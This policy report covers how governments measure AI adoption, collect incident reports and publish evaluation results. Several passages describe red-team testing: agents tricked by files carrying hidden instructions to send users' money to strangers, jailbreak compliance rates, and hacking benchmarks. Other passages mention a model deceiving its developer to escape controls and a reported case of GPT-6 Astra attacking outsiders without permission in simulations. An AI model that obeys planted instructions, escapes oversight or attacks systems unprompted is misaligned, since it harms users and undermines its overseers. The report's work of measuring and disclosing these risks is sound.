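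The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to explain the jump. Only about 21% of EU businesses that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. The old American question about production therefore missed most users. It also made the United States appear to lag Europe in surveys of businesses, although surveys of workers put it ahead. Several early papers had taken the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly.

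As with METR's change of tasks, multiplying the old series by a fixed number would not make it comparable with the new one. Allen found that the new wording raised the measured rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it interrupted the record of growth since 2023. The bureau was probably right to change the question anyway, since the old one had become a poor measure of what most officials wanted to know. But it could have kept the series going by asking half the businesses the old question and the other half the new one for several months.

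In October 2026 the bureau had to change the wording again because President Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that the old name was AI, and gives different examples. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the measured rate was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. With 20,000 responses per round, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly one percentage point between rounds, so the new wording had no visible effect on the total.

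The measured rate of AI use also depends on how firms are weighted. Fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers and use AI more than small firms do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports, from a single set of Census answers, that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A ministry needs the lower figure to help small businesses adopt AI and the higher one to plan for changes to jobs.

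Estimates of AI use also depend on who is asked. In Britain, 55% of employed people told the ONS that they use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses said they use it. Some employees probably use chatbots that their employers don't count or know about. Allen suggests that senior executives may now feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. Ramp's payment records don't depend on anyone's honesty or memory, but they miss free tools and cover only Ramp's customers, who may be unusually keen on new technology.

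Low response rates could cause a larger error than random sampling does. About one in ten businesses answers the Census survey. If businesses that use AI were twice as likely to reply as others, a true adoption rate of 14% would appear as 25%. Statisticians correct for differences in size and industry between businesses that reply and those that don't, but they can't fully correct for differences in interest in AI. Telephoning a random sample of businesses that didn't reply would show how large the problem is.

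Adoption figures are also a poor measure of how much a business uses AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In Britain, 10% of the businesses that use AI told the ONS they use it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses with ten or more staff. The ONS began asking about extent of use only in June 2026. The answers will probably become more useful than the main adoption figure, which can't rise much further once most businesses use AI for something.

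### Company usage data

Anthropic publishes a regular series, the Anthropic Economic Index, with data on how people use its Claude models. In January 2026 it introduced measures based on Claude's answers to set questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions cover how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use.

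This method protects privacy because a program reads the conversations and analysts work mainly with totals. However, it also has Claude grade its own work, so the success rates may be too high. Anthropic could check these rates by having people grade a sample of conversations from users who consent.

The timing of a sample can distort comparisons. Anthropic's March report compared conversations sampled from 5 to 12 February, the week the company released a new model, with a sample from November. Any change between the two could reflect the new model, the publicity around it or the time of year. By June Anthropic was sampling some conversations every day, so a single unusual week mattered much less. It had also begun linking usage data to survey responses, and found that people who automate the most with Claude expect AI to take over more of their tasks but are also the most optimistic about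 their pay and job security. The survey covered people who chose to use Claude, so it may have missed workers who lost their jobs to automation.

OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025, which found that over 70% of messages on personal accounts were unrelated to work. Officials can't simply combine the two companies' figures, because each company chose its own categories and has different customers.

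Outside researchers have usually had to choose between company reports on questions the company chose and public collections of conversations that contain too much casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups chose the questions and designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals. Because Anthropic ran the collection, nobody outside the company could confirm that the sample was complete.

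A government could require the largest hosts to report a short list of totals every month in a common format:

- active users and volume of use, by industry and region
- hours worked by AI agents, separately from ordinary chat
- requests refused and accounts closed for misuse, by type of misuse
- time during which the service was unavailable, since hospitals and banks may come to depend on it

The government would not need to see any conversations if companies reported only totals. It should also tell companies to leave out very small totals, because "two users in this town asked about this rare disease" could identify someone. Stein and colleagues cite a British precedent in which payment companies regularly give aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They also suggest, as a model for AI, the ONS's power under the Digital Economy Act 2017 to compel businesses to answer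 some surveys.

Hosts often don't know how their customers' customers use AI. If a software firm sells a note-taking tool to hospitals, the host may record the use under "software" when it belongs under "health". For sensitive sectors, the government would therefore also have to ask the application developers.

Misuse totals are harder to interpret than user numbers. A company that closes twice as many accounts for misuse may have twice as much of it, or may be better at detecting it. If the press treats a high number as a scandal, companies also have a reason to look less carefully. Governments should ask how each company detects misuse and when it changed its method.

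### Incident reports

Counts of AI incidents can differ greatly depending on how an incident is defined. The four systems below differ in what they count and who does the reporting.

| System | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
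| California | Mainly catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries after a loss of control or theft of a model | Frontier developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for developers, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm from AI, and events that could have led to harm | Software that collects news reports | None |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm involving AI | Anyone, with editors reviewing submissions | None |

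The European Commission's draft guidance defines reportable events broadly, including those that lead to harm only indirectly, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers report to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins, so 27 countries will have to apply the definition in the same way before anyone can compare their totals. Providers that only the EU's AI Office supervises will report to that office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies may also have to report the same event under the EU's cybersecurity or financial rules, so officials need a common reference number to avoid counting it twice.

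The European Commission had expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026, but a July amendment to the AI Act delayed the obligations for high-risk systems (A&O Shearman, 2026). The EU will therefore not have a full year of figures for some time.

California's system covers much rarer events. The state's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The system also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls outside a test, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold for the law's other main duties. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the National Law Review.

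The two laws would treat many incidents differently. A hiring system that illegally rejects older applicants could be a serious incident in the EU, because it breaches fundamental rights, but it is far below California's threshold. During tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real systems. Those attacks would probably not count as incidents under either law unless they caused serious harm. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database can include them because both accept near misses.

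California has not yet published any totals. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first annual report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the press, so they tend to miss harm in places or languages with few reporters. A single famous case can also prompt journalists to look for others.

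### Why more reports may not mean more risk

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose people use an AI product 100 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes an incident, and people report 5% of incidents. That makes 10,000 incidents and 500 reports. The next year, use doubles and a new website makes reporting easier, so people report 10% of incidents. There are now 20,000 incidents and 2,000 reports. Reports have quadrupled, but the risk per use is still one in 10,000.

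Officials therefore need to measure how much people use the product. Dividing reports by use corrects for the growth in use in this example, but the rate still doubles, from five reports per million uses to ten. To correct for the rest of the increase, officials have to estimate what share of incidents people report.

A regulator can estimate the total number of AI incidents, including unreported ones, by comparing two lists. Suppose the regulator has 500 reports, an insurers' association has records of 400 incidents from the same year, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The regulator has found 5% of the insurers' incidents. If it has also found 5% of all incidents, the true total is about 500 / 0.05 = 10,000. This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents tend to appear on both, so the estimate is usually too low. A survey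 asking a random sample of users whether AI has harmed them, and whether they told anyone, would be a useful check.

The denominator of an incident rate has to suit the product. For a chatbot, the number of conversations may be enough. An agent can work for hours on one request, so incidents per user could rise only because each user gives it more to do. Hours of agent work, or the number of actions that affect other systems, would be a fairer denominator.

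Changing the definition of an incident can have the same effect as changing the reporting rate. If the regulator starts to accept reports of near misses, the total may jump even if nothing else has changed. The regulator should label near misses separately and keep publishing the total under the old definition. Counting deaths and serious injuries separately also helps, because people are less likely to overlook them and the share reported will probably change less from year to year.

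The 56% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database could reflect more use, more press attention, more dangerous systems, or some mixture. It justifies looking at the individual cases but is not evidence that AI became 56% more dangerous.

### Drug safety and aviation

Drug regulators have dealt with missing reports for decades. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The 5% in the example above is therefore realistic for a voluntary system.

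The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links reports from individual doctors to data on the whole population taking a drug. An unusual group of reports suggests a problem, and the population data help the FDA judge whether the drug is causing it. The agency can then require a new warning or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market. AI regulators could combine individual reports and population data in the same way. They could also copy the FDA's practice of acting on what it finds, since Stein and colleagues cite evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

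Other features of drug safety monitoring are harder to apply to AI. A pill has the same ingredients from one month to the next, and pharmacies and insurers keep records of who took it. A developer can change an AI model overnight, and someone harmed by an application may not know which model it used, or that it used AI at all. Incident reports therefore need to give the exact model version and the date, and the application developer will often have to supply these details. Doctors can also recognise many side effects by examining a patient, whereas an applicant can't tell from a rejection letter whether the software was biased.

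Aviation is a better model for learning from near misses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others, and removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. NASA can't punish anyone, so people have less to fear from reporting mistakes to it. A government could give a similar job to a body that neither regulates AI companies nor promotes them. Reporting would still need to be compulsory for serious cases, because a company that expects a lawsuit may not report voluntarily.

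Logs of an agent's actions could serve the same purpose as an aircraft's flight recorder, provided that companies keep them long enough and investigators can get them. It would also be worth copying the independence of air accident investigators. However, harm from AI is harder to track than air accidents, because anyone can build an application on an AI model, while airlines are few and easy to identify. Most of the harm is also much less visible than a crash, which is almost impossible to hide. Even in transport, the evidence Stein and colleagues cite links accident investigation boards to sharp falls in deaths only in high-income countries. A country that copies the reporting form without paying for investigators and enforcement may see little benefit.

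### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Officials should first collect data that are easy to gather and reveal little about individuals. An extra survey question that takes half a minute to answer would take 38,637 businesses about 320 hours in total, which is a small burden for a national figure. Monthly totals from a few large hosts are also easy to gather once the companies have agreed on the categories.

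Chat logs, at the other extreme, can reveal illnesses, affairs and trade secrets, and a leak can't be undone. Governments rarely need them for statistics. Researchers who need real conversations, for instance to study whether chatbots encourage dependence, can ask users to donate them. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the results may not hold for everyone, but this is usually better than having the state keep an archive of private conversations.

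Companies reasonably argue that publishing usage figures by industry could show competitors where to sell. The government can reduce this harm by publishing combined totals for all companies after a delay of a few months. The concern doesn't justify keeping everything secret, and an agency that deals with companies only in private may start to put their interests ahead of the public's.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they share a report with the legislature, the governor or other agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that even those recipients may get a redacted version. Secrecy is sensible for a report that describes how to bypass a safeguard, but the annual report should include a count of incidents by type and severity, which would give attackers almost no useful information.

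Investigating an incident costs much more than answering a survey, and a small company may have nobody to do it. Governments can therefore ask every company for a short report of any serious incident, but ask only large companies for regular statistics on minor ones. A government should also pay for some independent checks, even though leaving all the monitoring to companies would cost it less. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives.

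### Open-weight models and internal use

Nobody has complete usage data for open-weight models. When a customer runs one through a cloud company, that company can report the volume of use, much as OpenAI or Anthropic could for their own models. But people can also run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor any host sees what they do. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download may serve a million users or none.

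Surveys can fill part of this gap. The Census Bureau and the ONS could ask businesses that use AI whether they run any models on their own equipment. If the share that did so grew, officials would know that the totals from hosts were missing more of the market. Surveys would not capture misuse by criminals, so the government would have to rely on victims, police and security companies for that information. Investigators would often be unable to tell which model the criminals had used.

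AI companies have excellent records of how they use models internally, but almost nobody outside sees them. A business survey would count an AI company as one business that uses AI, however many agents it runs. California's quarterly risk summaries cover some of this internal use, but they describe catastrophic risks and don't measure the use.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a company could report. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees, and junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. That amount of reading matters for safety as well as employment, because people can't catch mistakes in work they don't read.

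Anthropic chose to publish these figures and could stop at any time. A government could ask each frontier developer for the same few numbers every quarter, such as agent hours, the share of agents' work that a person reviews, and the number of times monitoring blocked an agent's action. This would cost little because so few companies are involved. Officials would have to keep most details confidential, but they could publish the combined agent hours and the overall share of work that people review.

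## Checking results and deciding what to publish

Officials act on a testing body's figures and newspapers repeat them, so a mistake is hard to take back after publication. A testing body can catch many mistakes beforehand through an internal review, a fact check by the developer, a second laboratory's results and a record of changes to the method. It then has to decide who may see the results. Britain and the United States have made different choices, and in 2026 the American choice became the subject of a political dispute.

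### Checks before release

In an internal review, someone who did not run the test recalculates the scores from the raw records and reads a sample of the failed attempts. A model can fail because a tool broke or a setting was wrong, which you can't tell from the score alone. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out what an international network of AI institutes agrees on, recommends such checks even for evaluators with few resources.

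CAISI made a similar check when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the centre first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests, to rule out errors in how it was running the model. It also found that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Leaving the prompt out would have understated the model's ability and given Z.ai fair grounds to complain.

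The developer should see a draft for a fixed period, perhaps a week, so that it can correct facts such as the model version and point out details that would help attackers. It should not be able to block publication or rewrite the conclusions. If it disagrees, the testers can print its view next to their own. CAISI does something like this in the GLM-5.2 report when it quotes Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability is roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then adds that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI keeps private.

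When a developer gives testers privileged access, its right to check their report for errors can become a power to block publication. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 using extra information from OpenAI, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. NIST's face recognition programme avoids the problem because developers agree in advance that NIST may publish the results. Other testing bodies should also settle publication rights in the access agreement, before anyone knows the results.

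A second laboratory can repeat the same tasks with the same settings to catch mistakes in running the test. It can also use different tasks to check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. A small discrepancy in GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench shows why repeating a test is useful. In this public test, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI reported a score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, first published six days later, reported 24%.

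If the two figures have similar errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. The joint assessment doesn't explain the gap, which is too small to change any conclusion about GLM-5.2. But readers could easily mistake a rise of 2.6 points between two versions of a model for progress.

A record giving the date of each change, the reason for it and the old figure would let readers find out why a figure changed. The joint assessment's web page is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but doesn't say what changed. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the network's advice on documenting tests, which is to keep numbered versions of the test code and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring method.

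### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

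Network members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of a model's tendencies and experiments on how much AI helps people, so it doesn't yet apply to much of the evidence governments use on hacking and weapons. The network plans to work on agents next.

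The members have also run three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods. The first, in 2024, used a single open model, Llama 3.1 405B. NIST described that exercise as a starting point for discussing how each institute tests. The later exercises covered languages and agents.

#### Ten languages

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore's institute led the work. The participating institutes translated about 700 prompts into nine languages other than English, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced more than 6,000 translations. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, piracy or invading someone's privacy, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable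 or not, and people who knew the language then marked the same answers.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85% of the time on average, and the other's 74%. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing setup affected the results.

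The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge accepted these answers because of the warning.

Errors of this size could reverse a comparison. Suppose people accept 85% of a model's answers in English and 75% in Japanese. If the AI judge wrongly accepts another 5% of the English answers and 19% of the Japanese ones, it will score the model at 90% in English and 94% in Japanese. A minister reading those scores would wrongly conclude that the safeguards work better in Japanese. Testers therefore have to check the judge against people's decisions in each language before using it to compare languages.

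Translation also changed what some questions measured. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team, which evaluated the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, annotators considered direct refusals impolite and models tended to avoid them, so counting only direct refusals would understate how often a model declined.

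#### Agents

In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved from testing chat answers to testing agents that could use simulated tools such as email and banking. They gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests for fraud or private data. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%.

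Those rates reflect technical failures as well as safety. In some of the harmless tasks, the exercise counted an agent as failing if it couldn't work its tools, even if it had done nothing dangerous. Execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. In other languages, translators had sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, which could make the tool fail. A government that uses this kind of test should report dangerous actions, unnecessary refusals and technical failures separately.

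Judging was harder too. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but an AI judge sometimes passed the agent because it had not finished the task. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding how to judge such cases before the test.

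In a separate part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models the same 119 hacking tasks and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Ten attempts at each task gave little more precision than five, so the institutes could make fewer attempts and use the time saved to test more tasks.

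Doubling the token budget hardly helped the model that most often ran out of tokens. UK AISI later found that newer models do much better with larger budgets, so advice about test settings can go out of date. The network should repeat these experiments on new models before turning the results into a standard.

#### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had the more immediate purpose of giving defenders notice before the weights were published. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They ran only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

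On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The institutes' first finding was that the model performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* emphasised the one success. Both are accurate, but the average matters more for comparing countries, and the success matters more to a company with a weak network, since anyone can now download the model.

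CAISI compares models that haven't all taken the same tests by using a method based on item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it 91% of the time. The method works well only if models share enough tasks and the tasks measure roughly the same ability. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' scores.

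### Aggregated trends and named evaluations

Most charts in the UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report track the progress of the best models without ranking companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's aims as transparency, public understanding and a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. These charts suit those aims because officials planning hospital defences, for example, need to know what attackers may soon be able to do, whichever company makes the model.

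Leaving out model names makes published results less useful to buyers. The institute found that one model's safeguards against biological misuse held out about 40 times as long as another's, but it did not say which models they were, information that a company choosing between them would want.

AISI publishes separate results for named models, some of them unflattering, but avoids ranking the models in a league table. Its list of posts includes evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a September 2026 finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders without permission.

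CAISI's named evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%.

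The findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI judged it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked it.

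Developers of open models criticized the DeepSeek report's framing, objecting that CAISI had reported no hidden spyware or back door, yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The safeguard comparison also needs careful interpretation, because CAISI downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers but reaches the American ones through commercial services, which can add their own filters. The comparison is fair for a business that plans to run an open model itself, but less informative about what customers of the Chinese company's own service get. CAISI acknowledges in the GLM-5.2 report that tests of that service might give different results.

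The selection of models is a bigger problem than the wording of reports. The GLM-5.2 report has a neutral title and credits the model with resisting hijacking, but it includes American models only for comparison. CAISI's reports cover the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail and those of American models much less. CAISI was following Lutnick's instructions to assess rival countries' systems. Its parent department also promotes American AI abroad. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators disclose such interests next to their results.

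### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

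CAISI nevertheless published at least three more evaluations:

- **GLM-5.2:** CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.
- **Kimi K3:** The joint assessment with UK AISI appeared on 23 July.
- **GLM-5.3:** Z.ai announced this model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's notice mentions the release of the weights, so it can't have appeared before late August.

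Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing some of its safety reports. On 8 November the Associated Press went further and wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

That statement is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's posts also includes a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both documents use the centre's new name, so they date from the autumn. But the list shows no new model evaluations after GLM-5.3, which may be what the Associated Press meant.

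CAISI has published no separate evaluation of an American frontier model since the June instruction, although it has agreements to test models from five American companies. The list shows none from the year before the instruction either, and the last was a joint test with UK AISI in late 2024. So the instruction seems to have kept CAISI from starting a series on American models more than it ended an existing one. It either exempted Chinese models from the start or allowed exceptions for them.

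CAISI still published some results for American models. Its GLM-5.2 report included their ExploitBench scores for comparison: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Officials evidently did not consider every American model's score too dangerous to release.

The administration has also withheld the rules for its new testing framework. In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to give the group key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore lack both the framework's criteria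 and the test results.

### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Attackers can learn from a detailed report. A published jailbreak gives them instructions to follow, and a full account of a hacking benchmark could reveal which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts the argument about benchmarks in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the order's secrecy.

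Tests also lose their value when their questions leak. The Canadian institute thinks testers have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can generate similar ones from any they see.

Companies may also share less if a testing body embarrasses them. This is a serious risk where access is voluntary, but Britain's experience suggests it is manageable. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in September 2026, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

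Publishing data and reports helps outsiders catch errors. Independent researchers could reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had published its data. Readers can notice the two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 only because both reports are public. If one report had been secret, officials might have relied on either score without knowing about the other.

The public also needs the results to judge the government. Hickok contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. She adds that many cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure, who have to defend against the models, won't learn the results. An allied country's health ministry also can't prepare for a model's abilities if the US government keeps them secret, and it has little reason to trust an American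 approval that nobody can explain.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws. They are much weaker for a released model's score. Criminals might use a score to choose a model, but they can also try the models themselves or read other published results. There is even less reason to hide the version tested, the number of tasks or the definition of a pass.

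### Partial disclosure

The Canadian institute suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to developers. For a test of hacking ability, this could work as follows.

| Information | Public | Cleared reviewers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, model version, number of tasks, settings and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and margin of error | Yes, after a short delay if necessary | Yes | Yes |
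| Test questions and answers | A few invented examples | Yes | No |
| Ways past the model's safeguards | Only how much effort they took | Yes | Yes |
| Unrepaired flaws in other companies' software | After a repair is available | Only if they need them | No, unless it makes the software |

Delaying publication works well when somebody can use the time to fix a problem, but it does little good when there is no fix, as with dangerous biological knowledge in a model whose weights are already public. Delay also makes the figures out of date. If the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, a figure for the best models published three months late will be about a third too low. A delay therefore needs an end date. The June instruction tied the pause to implementing the order, and officials presented the new framework to companies on 4 August, but no reports on American models followed.

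Aggregated scores protect companies from unfavourable comparisons and show the public the general trend. The secrecy they provide is limited because there are so few frontier developers. If a testing body publishes the average score of four companies' models and three of the companies announce their own scores, anyone can work out the fourth. Aggregation also prevents outsiders from checking the result for a particular model. It is most useful for long-term planning and is a poor substitute for a warning about one product.

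Reviewers with security clearances can examine everything, including the questions, so they can catch technical errors without leaking the material. They could be congressional auditors, or specialists at a national laboratory or an allied institute. Executive Order 14409 does not provide for such a review. Hickok notes that it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and requires no unclassified summary. When a review is secret, the public has to rely on the reviewers being independent. The reviewers should be free to publish a short statement on whether they reproduced the score and whether anyone changed the conclusions after the testers had finished.

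A testing body should choose between these forms before it runs the test, when nobody knows whom the result will embarrass. It could publish a short notice saying what it will test, what form the results will take and the latest date it will release them. For an unreleased model, the notice could leave out the name until launch. If the date passed without a report, Congress and the press would know what was missing and could ask who had held it back.

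## Using the findings in policy decisions

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American testing centre, CAISI, can't order companies, hospitals or other government departments to do anything, so their findings affect policy only if they reach someone with the power to act while there is still time.

### Routes from a finding to an action

| Route | Who acts | Usual speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
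| Private briefing | Ministers, officials and security agencies | Hours to days | UK AISI's briefings for security partners in 2025 |
| Public guidance | A minister, regulator or cyber agency gives advice, and businesses decide whether to follow it | Days to weeks | British ministers' letter to businesses in April 2026 |
| Order under existing powers | A department that already has the legal authority | Hours to weeks | US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
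| Procurement rule | A purchasing office, then suppliers that want the contract | Months | Buyers that require a NIST face recognition test |
| Technical standard | A standards body, then the companies that adopt it | Years | NIST's encryption standards for resisting quantum computers, begun in 2016 and first issued in 2024 |
| Legislation | A parliament, then regulators | Usually years | The EU AI Act, proposed in 2021 and in force from 2024 |
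| Trigger fixed in advance | The official or company that the rule names | Days after the result | A developer's duty to notify the EU within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold |

Legislation is slow compared with the technology. If models' cyber time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years that a major law can take. It is therefore better not to write specific test scores into a law. The law can establish the power to act and the procedure, and let an agency update the numbers.

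The faster routes depend on existing powers, but an office that receives a finding quickly may still lack the staff or money to act on it. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the agency that protects civilian networks (CISA) 30 days to issue binding directives on defending federal systems. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute the fixes. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology objected in CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competence of the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

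Governments can also use their buying power for reasons unrelated to any test. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

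Most governments can't test frontier models in depth, and even Britain can't study every risk itself. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common summary of the research. World leaders asked for it at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

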